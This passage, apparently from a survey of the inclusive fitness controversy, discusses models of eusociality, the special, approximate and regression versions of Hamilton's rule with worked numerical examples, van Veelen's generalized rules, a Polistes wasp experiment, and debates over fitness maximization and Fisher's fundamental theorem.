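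Field measurements are mixed too. Some studies found that helpers gain enough through relatives to satisfy Hamilton's rule. In several other species of bees and wasps, helpers did worse than they could expect to by leaving to breed, possibly because their mothers leave them little choice. In the bee *Megalopta genalis*, how mothers feed their daughters appears to influence whether the daughters become helpers. If a mother can impose the role, whether her daughters help doesn't depend on how many males she mated with.

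Single mating therefore looks like a common starting point for eusociality in nature, but it is not mathematically necessary. Its importance depends on whether helpers can inherit the nest and on who decides if they help.

### Rerunning the 2010 model

Liao and colleagues accepted the 2010 method but let relatedness vary in the simpler version of the model. Before a daughter stays or leaves, there is a probability r that she is with her own mother; otherwise she is with a random mother. Her relatedness to the queen she might help is therefore r. As in the 2010 model, only daughters with the eusocial allele ever stay.

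As relatedness fell, helpers had to raise the queen's birth rate by more for eusociality to evolve. At zero relatedness, it did not evolve even when helpers multiplied her birth rate by a thousand, because they then assist queens of both types equally often, while only the eusocial type loses daughters who could have founded their own nests. Relatedness thus affects whether the eusocial allele can spread at all, whereas Wilson had continued to maintain that it affects only how fast the allele spreads.

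Next, Liao and colleagues let the queen's allele determine whether the daughters in her nest stayed. This reversed the effect of relatedness, so eusociality evolved more easily when the daughters in the nest were less closely related to the queen. A eusocial queen gained from keeping other queens' daughters as workers because their families, rather than hers, lost the offspring those daughters would have had. Queen and daughter control gave the same result only when relatedness was 1. At any lower relatedness, selection on queens favoured helping under some conditions where selection on daughters opposed it. Inclusive fitness theory had long predicted this conflict of interest, which counts against the 2010 article's comparison of workers to robots built by the queen.

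If queens had been in control from the start, one would expect eusociality to have begun in groups with low relatedness. Liao and colleagues cite comparative evidence that relatedness was high at every origin, and they take this as a reason to think that daughters' own genes mattered.

They also tested the claim that eusociality is very hard to evolve, again with r equal to 1. The original example needed an eightfold increase in the queen's birth rate partly because the first worker provided no benefit on her own and later daughters kept joining colonies that needed no more help. The table shows the lowest birth rates at which eusociality evolved in the examples they report. A solitary queen's birth rate is 0.5.

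| Assumptions | Birth rate with help | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Two workers needed, daughters stay with a fixed probability | 4 | 8 times |
| Two workers needed, daughters stay only while the colony is small | 3 | 6 times |
| First worker gives half the benefit, daughters stay with a fixed probability | 1.5 | 3 times |
| First worker gives half the benefit, daughters stay only while the colony is small, and the queen lives no longer with help | 1.6 | 3.2 times |

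The last row comes closest to a simple calculation with Hamilton's rule. A worker gives up a birth rate of 0.5 by not breeding, so with r = 1 she breaks even if she adds 0.5 to the queen's birth rate. Two workers would then raise the queen's rate from 0.5 to 1.5. In the model, helping failed at 1.5 and succeeded at 1.6.

### The exchange with Nowak and Allen

Nowak and Allen replied a month later that the new models described nothing found in nature. Every daughter that leaves a nest in the mixing step is immediately replaced by one from elsewhere. If this represents mothers laying eggs in each other's nests, most mothers raise mainly other mothers' young whenever r is below 1/2. In one study that Liao and colleagues had cited for such behaviour, the share of eggs laid in others' nests was 2 per cent in one species, 7 per cent in another and at most 15 per cent in a third. Nowak and Allen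 thought comparing species with single and multiple mating would have been more meaningful.

This is a good objection to treating the model as a history of real insects. It is a weaker defence of the statement that relatedness "does not drive the evolution of eusociality", because one tests a causal claim by changing the supposed cause, even artificially. Nowak and Allen also explained the first result without using the word relatedness, saying that mixing gives solitary mothers helpful daughters and eusocial mothers daughters who leave. But relatedness, as Hamilton defined it from 1970, measures exactly who receives the help.

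They argued instead that relatedness is not necessary for eusociality, because eusociality evolved at zero relatedness in the model of queen control. This is true when a queen can force unrelated daughters to help. But the model does not show that an allele can spread by making its own carriers sacrifice themselves for non-relatives, which Hamilton's rule excludes.

Nowak and Allen had a stronger case on the difficulty of evolving eusociality. None of the new figures fell below the minimum given by the formula in the 2010 supplement. Liao and colleagues had corrected the impression left by the main example but, as they said themselves, had not found an error in the mathematics. Nowak and Allen added that the comparison with Hamilton's rule ignored deaths and treated daughters who stay and daughters who leave as equally valuable. They also complained that Liao and colleagues had not calculated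 inclusive fitness in either model where relatedness varied.

Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, focused on causation. Nowak and Allen had repeated the supplement's comparison of solitary species with equal relatedness. Queller and colleagues replied that Hamilton's rule obviously implies the same result, since differences must come from b and c if r is constant. By the same logic, they argued, one could hold birth and death rates constant, vary only relatedness, and conclude that those rates are not causes. They challenged Nowak and Allen to find a reasonable way to lower relatedness without making eusociality harder to evolve when daughters control their own behaviour.

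## 2011 to 2025: whether Hamilton's rule is general or true by definition

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson wrote in 2010 that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". Gardner, West and Wild, who defend inclusive fitness, replied in 2011 that "it is simply incorrect to claim that Hamilton's rule requires restrictive assumptions". Birch and Okasha argue that both statements are true. Both camps write the rule as rb > c, but they define b and c differently, and the definitions give different results when effects are not additive.

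### An example with synergy

Suppose organisms reproduce by cloning and meet in pairs, and each leaves 5 offspring if neither partner helps. Helping reduces the helper's offspring by c = 1 and increases the partner's by b = 2. If both help, each gains another d = 1.

| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Organism helps | 5 − 1 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Organism does not help | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 |

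An organism meets its own type with probability r = 0.25 and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If a share p of the population helps, a helper's partner helps with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a non-helper's partner with probability (1 − r)p. The average numbers of offspring are

helpers: 5 − c + (b + d)[r + (1 − r)p]

non-helpers: 5 + b(1 − r)p.

Helping spreads if helpers have the higher average. Subtracting the non-helpers' average from the helpers' gives the condition

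rb − c + d[r + (1 − r)p] > 0.

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.5 − 1 + 0.25 + 0.75p, or 0.75p − 0.25. Helping spreads only if more than a third of the population already helps, because when helpers are rare they seldom meet each other and so seldom gain the extra offspring. The same formula also gives the result for the opening table of payoffs, where synergy was negative and the population stabilized with a quarter of its members helping.

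In 1985, David Queller proposed a rule with a separate synergy term. The Amsterdam economist Matthijs van Veelen calls it Queller's rule in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025).

### Three versions of rb > c

Birch and Okasha distinguish three versions of Hamilton's rule. In the special version, b and c are the payoffs in a particular model, which are 2 and 1 here. Since 0.25 × 2 is less than 1, this version implies that helping always declines, which is wrong whenever more than a third of the population helps. The special version is exact only if effects are additive. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson had this version in mind.

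Theorists use the approximate version most. It assumes weak selection, as in Birch's example of alarm calls. Suppose every organism in the example helps with probability q, independently of its partner, and a new variant helps slightly more often. An additional act of help costs 1, but with probability q the partner also helps and the actor gains the synergy, so the average cost is 1 − q. Likewise, the average benefit to the partner is 2 + q. The variant spreads if 0.25 × (2 + q) > 1 − q, which requires q to be above 0.4. The payoffs are still non-additive, but the rule is accurate because the two variants behave almost identically. It would not be accurate if organisms that always help competed with organisms that never do.

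In the general version, also known as the regression form, b and c are slopes fitted to data on fitness. Gardner, West and Wild meant this version.

### How the regression form works

To apply the regression form, a biologist records how many offspring each organism has (w), whether it carries the helping allele (g = 1 or 0) and whether its partner does (g′ = 1 or 0). The next step is to find the numbers W₀, C and B for which

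w = W₀ − Cg + Bg′

comes closest to the data, in the sense that the squared errors have the smallest possible sum. When a third of the population in the example helps, the best fit is W₀ = 4.9, C = 0.6 and B = 2.4.

| Organism and partner | Share of population | Actual offspring | Fitted offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper with helper | 1/6 | 7 | 6.7 |
| Helper with non-helper | 1/6 | 4 | 4.3 |
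| Non-helper with helper | 1/6 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Non-helper with non-helper | 1/2 | 5 | 4.9 |

The equation is wrong in every row, but its errors cancel among helpers, because half of them have 0.3 more offspring than the equation gives and half have 0.3 fewer. The errors also cancel among non-helpers. The fitted averages for the two types are therefore exact, and they are enough to determine the direction of selection with Price's equation. The earlier derivation of Hamilton's rule then works with the fitted B and C in place of the payoffs, so helping spreads if rB > C.

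This cancellation occurs for any data, so the rule always gives the correct sign. But the fitted benefit and cost change with the composition of the population. The equation has no synergy term, so the fit adds part of the synergy to the benefit and subtracts the same amount from the cost. That amount is d[r + (1 − r)p]/(1 + r), which in the example is 0.2 + 0.6p.

| Share helping (p) | Fitted cost C | Fitted benefit B | rB − C | Helping |
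|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | −0.25 | declines |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 2.32 | −0.10 | declines |
| 1/3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 | does not change |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 2.56 | 0.20 | spreads |
| close to 1 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.50 | spreads |

The second-to-last column equals 0.75p − 0.25, the difference calculated directly from the payoffs. The payoffs are the same in every row.

### The case for the regression form

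Queller introduced this use of regression slopes in 1992, seven years after he published a version of the rule with a separate synergy term. Defenders of inclusive fitness mostly adopted the 1992 version, which keeps the rule in its familiar form.

The main attraction of the general version of Hamilton's rule is that it applies to every model. Birch and Okasha report that its defenders value it as a unifying principle because it shows what otherwise very different models have in common. In each one, a gene's total effect on its own frequency divides into a direct part, −C, and an indirect part, rB.

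Birch and Okasha also use the distinction between versions to settle a dispute over whether kin selection and group selection are equivalent. In 2012 van Veelen and colleagues argued that they are not, and that group selection is the more general theory. Birch and Okasha reply that this is true of the special version of Hamilton's rule, but that with the regression form the two theories are equivalent for individuals that live in separate groups, as Foster and colleagues had argued in 2006.

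Critics objected that the regression form uses statistical tools without the precautions statisticians take. Gardner, West and Wild answered that a theorist who writes down a covariance is not analysing data. They preferred to think of nature as the statistician, measuring each gene's effect by least squares. In literal terms, selection responds to how a gene's carriers do on average, and the regression slopes describe that average. Rousset made a similar point in 2015, writing that "neither data nor inferences are considered here".

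The generality of the regression form defends the mathematics of Hamilton's rule well. But as *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out, this form covers all natural selection, including cases in which relatedness is zero. If the rule holds whatever happens, it is unclear what it explains about any particular case.

### Does it predict anything?

Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, made the most detailed attack on the regression form. They point out that a biologist has to know how many offspring each organism left before fitting the slopes, and that these numbers already show whether the allele became more common. The sign of BR − C, as they write it, only repeats that information and gives none about the next generation.

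In the worked example, a biologist who studied the population when 20 per cent of its members helped would find B = 2.32 and C = 0.68, and would correctly conclude that helping was declining. But if the biologist treated these values as constants, they would wrongly predict that helping also declines when 60 per cent help, when in fact it spreads. One team of experimenters had met this problem when they applied the method to bacteria that cooperate to resist an antibiotic. They concluded that the measured values could not be used to predict what would happen if the population's structure or the bacteria's biochemistry changed.

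Nowak, McAvoy and colleagues (2017) showed in *The general form of Hamilton's rule makes no predictions* that B and C depend on the change in the average trait and so cannot predict it. A talk on the same result, *Hamilton's rule makes no prediction and cannot be tested empirically*, describes the rule as a relationship among regression slopes that is not specific to biology. The rule would also hold if w were people's income, g whether they owned a dog and g′ whether their neighbour did.

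The critics are right about prediction, and Birch and Okasha largely agree with them. A theorist who knows the payoffs can calculate B and C for every frequency, as in the table above, but the prediction then comes from the payoffs rather than from Hamilton's rule. Changing relatedness can also change the slopes. If 90 per cent of the population in the example helps, increasing r from 0.25 to 0.75 raises the fitted cost from 0.26 to 0.44. In some models, such changes are large enough that higher relatedness makes cooperation less likely to evolve.

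Birch and Okasha argue that the regression form still has value because a principle can explain without predicting, for example through unification. But biologists usually also want Hamilton's rule to give a causal explanation, namely that a behaviour spread because it helped relatives enough to make up for its cost.

### Do the slopes measure causes?

Biologists commonly classify behaviours by the signs of B and C. If both are positive, for example, they call the behaviour costly cooperation. Allen and colleagues invented three traits that this method misclassifies. Carriers of each trait choose their partners based on how well those partners are already doing.

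| Trait | What carriers do | Fitted values | Standard interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanger-on | Join a successful individual without affecting its fitness | B > 0, C < 0 | Mutually beneficial cooperation |
| Jealous | Attack a successful individual, reducing its offspring from 5 to 4 and their own from 1 to 0 | B > 0, C > 0 | Costly cooperation |
| Nurse | Help an unsuccessful individual, raising its expected offspring from 0 to 0.5 and lowering their own from 1 to 0.5 | B < 0, C > 0 | Spite |

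The jealous animals' victims still have more offspring than average after the attack, so having a jealous partner is correlated with high fitness, and the regression attributes that fitness to the partner. Something similar could happen in nature when a bird joins a successful pair's nest in the hope of inheriting it. A biologist who looked only at the regression slopes would mistake this self-interest for cooperation.

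These traits depend on a biased choice of partners, but the regression slopes can differ from causal effects even without that bias. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, imagined an experiment to measure the cost of a social action and found that, in a simple model, this cost differed from the regression cost.

In the worked example, the fitted cost of 0.6 matches none of the average costs of helping. When a third of the population helps, half of all helpers have a partner who also helps. A helper that stopped would gain 1 offspring if its partner was not helping and nothing if its partner was, so helping costs helpers 0.5 offspring on average. Only a quarter of non-helpers have a partner who helps, so starting to help would cost them 0.75 on average. The average over the whole population is 2/3. Okasha and Martens explore whether Fisher's concept of the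 average effect of substituting one gene for another could restore a causal meaning.

The regression form therefore holds for any data, but its b and c are not necessarily the benefit and cost of the behaviour. Finding out whether they are requires an experiment or a model of how the behaviour affects fitness.

### Can a field study find a violation?

If Hamilton's rule is true by definition, the field studies that set out to test it cannot have done so. For instance, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, used long-term data on this small bird to examine whether helping satisfies rb > c. They found that feeding other pairs' young lowers helpers' survival. A survey published the same year included 12 studies that had explicitly tested the rule, four of which reported apparent violations.

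Van Veelen (2018) argues in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* that these violations must be spurious. The 12 studies estimated b and c by linear regression, and under that definition the rule holds whatever the animals do, provided that relatedness is also calculated from the cooperative behaviour itself. Biologists who estimate relatedness from other genes may get a slightly different value, especially in a small sample, and the difference can look like a violation.

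The regression form also does not give unique values for b and c. Suppose an animal's siblings and cousins both affect its fitness. A biologist can fit an equation that includes only siblings or one that includes both siblings and cousins. The two equations may give different values for the benefit of a helpful sibling, but both give the correct direction of selection. Choosing between them requires a statistical test, which may select a nonlinear equation instead. Van Veelen concludes that the regression form cannot be both fully general and uniquely defined.

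Hamilton's rule can be violated if b and c are what he calls counterfactual effects, the difference it would make if an individual switched between helping and not helping. In the worked example, the population average cost is 1 − p and the average benefit is 2 + p. With these values, rb is greater than c only when p is above 0.4, but helping spreads once p is above 1/3. Between these two values, helping spreads although rb is less than c.

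A biologist would be unlikely to observe this violation. If 35 per cent of a population help, selection will raise that share past 40 per cent and on until everyone helps, at which point the rule and selection agree. Van Veelen shows that in many cases of synergy, selection moves the population out of the range in which the rule fails. Negative synergy is more promising for a test. If b = 6 and d = −1 in the example, with r and c unchanged, the population stops changing when a third of its members help. The average benefit is then 5.67 and the average cost 1.33. Relatedness times the average benefit is 1.42, which is greater than the average cost, yet helping no longer spreads.

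A meaningful test should therefore study species in which helpers and non-helpers coexist, and allow for non-linear effects. Van Veelen thinks a 2010 experiment on the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* came closest to this. The experimenters measured how well cooperating and cheating strains formed spores in different mixtures. But they chose the mixtures themselves, so they did not measure how often cooperators meet each other in nature.

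The special version of the rule, where payoffs are known in advance, can also be tested. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011) studied evolving robots and found that Hamilton's original rule was always accurate, even though selection was not weak and the robots' genes interacted with one another. But the costs and benefits of helping were additive, so the experiment did not test the condition most in dispute.

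### Van Veelen's family of rules

In 2025 van Veelen proposed a way to settle the argument. He accepts that the regression form of Hamilton's rule always gives the right direction of selection, but shows that many other rules do too, so its generality is no reason to prefer it.

His starting point is what he calls the Generalized Price equation, which replaces the actual numbers of offspring in Price's covariance with those predicted by a fitted model. As long as the model contains a constant and a linear term for the individual's own gene, the errors cancel as they did above and the covariance stays the same. The model may contain any other terms, such as the partner's gene, its square or the product of both partners' genes. Each choice of terms gives a different equation for the same change in gene frequency, and each equation gives a rule of the form

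r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + … > c.

There is one product for each additional term in the model. Each b measures the size of an effect on fitness, and each r measures how strongly that term is associated with the individual's own gene. Three of these rules apply to the worked example as follows:

| Rule | Terms in the fitted model | Condition for helping to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Non-social rule | Own gene | 0.75p − 0.25 > 0 |
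| Hamilton's rule | Own gene, partner's gene | 0.25 × (2.2 + 0.6p) > 0.8 − 0.6p |
| Queller's rule | Own gene, partner's gene, their product | 0.25 × 2 + (0.25 + 0.75p) × 1 > 1 |

All three conditions amount to p > 1/3, but only Queller's rule uses the actual payoffs of 2, 1 and 1 as its benefits and cost, and these stay the same as helping spreads. In that rule, the frequency p appears only in the second relatedness, which measures how often helpers meet other helpers. The rules are nested, in that Queller's rule becomes Hamilton's if there is no synergy, and Hamilton's becomes the non-social rule if partners have no effect on each other.

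Van Veelen's main argument is an analogy. Nobody uses the non-social rule to explain altruism, although it always gives the right sign, because it hides the effect on the partner inside a single number. He argues that biologists likewise should not use Hamilton's rule where there is synergy, because it hides the synergy inside b and c.

Choosing a rule therefore means choosing a model. A theorist knows the correct model, having written it, but a field biologist has to infer it from data with the usual statistical tests. Including an unnecessary term does little harm, since its coefficient will be close to zero, but leaving out a necessary term does more. Van Veelen simulated a population in which fitness depended only on the square of a genetic score. When he fitted a straight line, the estimated linear effect was 0.984 rather than zero. If the fitted values change when the composition of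 the population changes, the model may be missing a necessary term.

The family also includes rules for traits that have nothing to do with social behaviour. The animals described earlier leave 10 offspring if they carry one copy of each allele and 8 if they carry two copies of the same allele. Their fitness is 8 + 8x − 8x², where x is the fraction of an animal's copies that are a given allele. With random mating, van Veelen's rule for a quadratic model is that the allele spreads if 8 − 8(1/2 + p) > 0, where p is now that allele's frequency. The allele therefore spreads until its frequency is 1/2, as before.

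Van Veelen concludes that biologists should stop asking whether Hamilton's rule holds and ask which version applies to which behaviour.

### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published the article with three anonymous reviews and van Veelen's replies. One reviewer, who noted that van Veelen had been among the harshest critics of inclusive fitness, thought the article might be a big step towards reconciliation. But the reviewer doubted it would be useful in practice. Field biologists seldom estimate even the three quantities in Hamilton's rule, and usually compare species with higher and lower relatedness instead. Van Veelen agreed that such comparisons can continue, but considered them unambitious.

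Another reviewer accepted most of the mathematics but questioned the name of the Generalized Price equation, because its basic form covers exactly the same cases as Price's equation. Van Veelen agreed but kept the name, since the later steps do generalize earlier results. The reviewer also said that defenders of the regression form use its slopes to describe a population, not to infer what causes fitness, and that no real population follows a "true" mathematical model. Van Veelen dismissed the point about description, arguing that a theorist who has written a model with synergy gains nothing by replacing it with one that leaves synergy out. He replied that the lack of a true model is a problem for all of statistics, and that one should have as much confidence in a rule as in the model behind it.

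The third reviewer rejected the article outright, writing that it develops extensions "for a result that is already exactly correct". Van Veelen replied that he had repeatedly called Hamilton's rule exact in this sense, but that the other rules are exact too.

Van Veelen also answered Rousset in his replies, published with *The general version of Hamilton's rule*. Rousset had argued that the regression is not misspecified when there is synergy, because its errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the variables in the equation. Van Veelen pointed out that least-squares fitting guarantees both properties for every model, including the non-social one. In the table of actual and fitted offspring above, the errors are uncorrelated with either partner's gene, but pairs of helpers always do better than the equation predicts because it leaves out synergy.

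The regression form of Hamilton's rule is enough to divide a change in gene frequency into a direct and an indirect part. To find out what a behaviour does and how selection on it will change as it spreads, a biologist needs a rule whose b and c stay constant. Even that rule does not make predictions by itself, since van Veelen's method also starts from a known outcome, as Allen points out in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*. The method's advantage is that the fitted numbers describe the interaction more faithfully. For example, if offspring number is highest at an intermediate level of help, a straight line gives a single "benefit" that reveals little, while a quadratic curve can show the peak.

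*Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (2019) mentions the alternative of leaving b and c as effects on offspring number and changing the measure of relatedness instead. As its title suggests, the paper defends Hamilton's concept more modestly, as an approximation rather than an exact law.

### Increasing returns in a paper wasp

How much this matters in nature depends on how far real effects are from additive. Di Pietro, Caliari Oliveira and Wenseleers (2025), in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, studied this in *Polistes gallicus*, a paper wasp with small colonies and no physically distinct castes. They collected 20 nests near Barcelona, each founded by a single queen. They removed newly emerged workers until the colonies began to produce males and future queens, taking about half from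 some nests, a quarter from others and none from the rest. This imitated a population in which daughters stay at the nest with different probabilities.

Twelve colonies survived to produce males and future queens, four in each group. Their output rose in proportion to the total number of workers they had produced, so an extra worker added about as much output in a large colony as in a small one. But output rose more than proportionally with the share of daughters that stayed, because workers that emerge early help to raise more workers, who help in turn. With the birth and death rates that Di Pietro and colleagues used, their equations give about 3 living workers at the end of this growth period if half the daughters stay, 10 if three quarters stay and 38 if all do.

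The value of one daughter staying therefore depends on how many of her sisters also stay, which is a form of synergy. The evidence comes from only 12 colonies in one population. Because *Polistes* wasps have been eusocial for about 50 million years, the experiment can only approximate the conditions under which eusociality began.

Di Pietro and colleagues then used their measurements in a genetic model that does not assume weak selection. In the model, an allele that made daughters stay as helpers early in the season could spread even if they were no better at raising young than solitary mothers. At the productivity measured in *P. gallicus*, the allele could spread only if queens mated once, but at higher productivity it could also spread if they mated two or three times. This result agrees with the monogamy hypothesis about the usual route to eusociality, but not with the claim that single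 mating is necessary.

The model also favoured alleles with large effects. Some social wasps and bees have effective population sizes of only about 100, so chance changes their gene frequencies as much as it would in an ideal population of that size. An allele then needs an advantage of more than about 1 per cent for selection to outweigh chance, and alleles that make most of their carriers stay reach that threshold more easily. If eusociality began with such alleles, the approximate version of Hamilton's rule may be inaccurate for the transition that Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson set out to explain.

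## 2013 to 2021: when organisms can be said to maximize inclusive fitness

In 2013 Stuart West and Andy Gardner, two leading defenders of the theory, tried to shift the dispute from gene frequencies to design. Critics had treated inclusive fitness as one method among many for working out which genes spread. West and Gardner replied that it also explains what organisms should appear designed to maximize, and that the critics had no equally good answer to that question. They added that complex adaptations require selection to favour the same behaviour at most of an organism's genes, and that the critics had found nothing other than common ancestry that makes it do so. *The inclusive fitness controversy* quotes the opposite view from Allen and colleagues, who wrote in the same year that there is "no universal design principle" and that biologists do not need one to understand social behaviour.

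Selection might produce organisms that maximize no single quantity, so the lack of a rival answer from critics does not show that inclusive fitness is the right one. Paternotte (2020) calls inclusive fitness maximization probably the most widely believed claim of its kind in evolutionary theory, but biologists have meant several things by it.

### Four kinds of maximization

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch separates four claims about fitness maximization. Each concerns either the population's average fitness or the individual's own, and describes either where evolution stops or which way selection pushes.

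| | Where evolution stops | Which way selection pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | A population is stable only when its average fitness is at a peak, and always stable there | Selection reliably increases average fitness |
| Individual fitness | A population is stable only when every organism has the best phenotype available to it, and always stable then | Selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

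The two claims about averages hold in a simple model where a single gene affects survival, mating is random and fitness does not depend on how common each allele is. They can fail if any of these conditions is relaxed. In 1964 Patrick Moran described a two-gene model in which selection lowers average fitness. This can happen because reproduction separates alleles that work well together in a parent and puts them in combinations that work badly.

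Social behaviour can let a selfish gene spread while the average number of offspring falls, as Lehmann and Rousset (2014) show in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*. Suppose that a selfish act gives the actor 1 extra offspring and leaves a neighbour with 3 fewer, and that their relatedness is 0.1. The gene spreads because 1 is more than 0.1 × 3, although each act reduces the population's total by 2 offspring. This is compatible with Hamilton's proof that average inclusive fitness increases, because his measure leaves out the harm that organisms suffer from others.

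The claims about individuals are more promising because they allow for conflict. In the opening table of payoffs, when partners meet at random, an organism whose partner does not help does best by not helping either. Game theorists call this a best response, and they call a state in which everyone plays a best response a Nash equilibrium. Average fitness in such a state can be very low.

Genetics can still prevent organisms from reaching their best phenotype, as with the animals described earlier that do best with one copy of each of two alleles. The sickle-cell allele is a real example, since one copy protects people against malaria but two cause severe anaemia. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared evolution to a streetcar that makes many such temporary stops. Eventually a mutation removes the genetic obstacle, and the streetcar moves on until it reaches a Nash equilibrium. Birch replies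 that this requires suitable mutations and an environment that stays the same for long enough, which theory alone cannot guarantee. There may also be no final stop, because in some species three types beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and selection favours each in turn.

Grafen's 2006 proof does not fill these gaps. If every animal in such a population had one copy of each allele, all would have the best phenotype, and by Grafen's criteria there would be nothing for selection to act on. But half of their offspring would inherit an inferior combination. Birch concludes that biologists should look for the conditions under which selection maximizes fitness, rather than for a law that it always does. If a trait is close to the best available, they can ask whether its history met those conditions.

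### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection appears to contradict Moran. In 1930 Fisher stated that average fitness increases at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the part of the variation due to the separate, summed effects of genes. Variance is never negative, so it seems that selection can never lower average fitness.

The opening table shows what is wrong with this reading. Suppose again that half the population helps and that partners meet at random. After one generation, the share of helpers has fallen to about 30.6 per cent. One can then calculate the change in average fitness in two ways:

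| | Helpers | Non-helpers | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 5.5 | 12.5 | 9 | |
| Second generation, with each type's fitness held at its old value | 5.5 | 12.5 | 10.36 | + 1.36 |
| Second generation, actual values | 3.36 | 9.58 | 7.68 | − 1.32 |

The variance between the types is 0.5 × 0.5 × 7² = 12.25. Dividing this by the average fitness of 9, as the version of the theorem for separate generations requires, gives 1.36, which matches the middle row exactly. In 1972 Price proposed that Fisher meant only this partial change, in which the average effect of each gene stays constant. Actual average fitness falls because everyone now meets fewer helpers.

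Some theorists, including Frank and Grafen, treat the partial change as the part due to natural selection. Birch objects that selection also caused the shortage of helpers, so the shortage must be counted among selection's effects. Okasha has suggested reading the theorem as a statement about selection in a constant environment, counting the other genes in the population as part of that environment. But in cases like this one, selection cannot act without changing that environment. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, nevertheless bases his account of what adaptations are for on Fisher's theorem. The example suggests that the theorem is too weak a foundation for social traits, since the partial change is an improvement even though the number of offspring per head falls by more than a tenth.

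### A helping gene that should not spread

The most important maximization claim for inclusive fitness concerns individuals and best responses, and a single game is enough to test it. We can use the earlier game with synergy, in which pairs of cloning organisms each leave 5 offspring if neither helps, but with r = 0.5, b = 2, c = 1.2 and d = 1.

| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
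| Organism helps | 5 − 1.2 + 2 + 1 = 6.8 | 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 |
| Organism does not help | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 |

If an agent in a population of non-helpers tries to maximize its own number of offspring plus half of its partner's, it should not help. Helping would give it 1.2 fewer offspring and its partner 2 more, which count as 1, so the total would change by −1.2 + 1 = −0.2.

If a rare gene makes its carriers help, half of them meet another carrier and gain 6.8 − 5 = 1.8 offspring compared with non-helpers, and the other half meet a non-helper and lose 1.2. The average effect is 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.3, so the gene spreads. As it spreads, carriers meet other helpers more often, so it keeps spreading until everyone helps.

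The agent's calculation fails because it treats the partner's behaviour as fixed. A carrier's partner is likely to carry the gene too, in which case both gain the synergistic benefit. If effects were additive, this would not matter, because the value of helping would not depend on what the partner does.

### Grafen's 1979 game between relatives

Grafen identified this problem in 1979, in an analysis of animals that fight over resources with their relatives. He proposed that an organism's payoff for a behaviour in such games should instead be r times what it would get against a partner behaving the same way, plus 1 − r times what it would get against its actual partner, where r is relatedness. This payoff is the average number of offspring that carriers of a rare gene for that behaviour would have.

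The table compares the gain from helping under the two measures. The agent's weighted sum is its own offspring plus half of its partner's.

| Rest of the population | Gain in the weighted sum | Gain in Grafen's payoff | What selection does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps | − 0.2 | 5.3 − 5 = + 0.3 | Helping spreads |
| Everyone helps | − 0.2 + 0.5 × 3 = + 1.3 | 6.8 − 6 = + 0.8 | Helping persists |

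Agents maximizing the weighted sum could settle on either behaviour, since each is a best response to itself. Agents maximizing Grafen's payoff would settle only on helping, the only behaviour that selection preserves here.

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, examined this kind of game in general. They found that when effects are not additive, organisms need not behave as if maximizing the weighted sum, but do behave as if maximizing Grafen's payoff. Lehmann and colleagues got a similar result in a 2015 model in which groups of any fixed size exchange migrants.

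However, Grafen's payoff is a strange goal for an animal to have. An animal with this goal would choose as though its own decision to help had a 1/2 chance of making its partner help too, but a bird that starts guarding its sister's nest does not change its sister's genes. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, by Levin and Grafen, makes this objection to all measures based on average offspring number. It argues that these measures predict which gene spreads but cannot describe what an individual appears to be trying to achieve, because part of what they count is outside the individual's control.

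### Why small mutations restore agreement

The helping gene in the example turns an organism that never helps into one that always does. Suppose instead that it makes its carriers help with probability x, independently of whether their partner helps on the same occasion. Carriers lose 1.2x by helping. Half of them have a partner with the same gene, so on average they gain 0.5 × 2x = x from being helped. They receive the synergy only if both partners carry the gene and both happen to help, which adds 0.5x². The net effect is

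−0.2x + 0.5x².

| Chance that a carrier helps (x) | Without synergy | Synergy | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | − 0.002 | + 0.00005 | − 0.00195 |
| 0.1 | − 0.02 | + 0.005 | − 0.015 |
| 0.4 | − 0.08 | + 0.08 | 0 |
| 1 | − 0.2 | + 0.5 | + 0.3 |

Selection therefore eliminates a gene that makes its carriers help only occasionally, as the agent's calculation implies. A gene can spread only if it makes its carriers help more than 40 per cent of the time.

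The agreement also holds in populations where everyone already helps with probability q. If average costs and benefits are calculated as for the approximate version of Hamilton's rule, the agent should help more when 0.5 × (2 + q) is greater than 1.2 − q, which means q is above about 0.13. A gene that slightly increases helping spreads under the same condition. Below that level, a series of small mutations would eliminate helping, and above it they would make helping universal.

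A population of non-helpers is thus at a local peak. Its members are maximizing the agent's weighted sum, and small mutations cannot move the population off the peak, but a single large one can. Whether organisms maximize inclusive fitness when effects are non-additive depends on which mutations occur.

### Maximization by alleles and by individuals

Even when mutations are small, the quantity being maximized may be hard to interpret. Lehmann and Rousset illustrate this with a model in which an organism sacrifices itself with probability z and its partner does so with probability z′. Its expected number of offspring is proportional to (1 − z)(1 + az′), where a is the value of the partner's sacrifice. Selection by small steps stops at

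z = (ar − 1)/(a(1 + r)).

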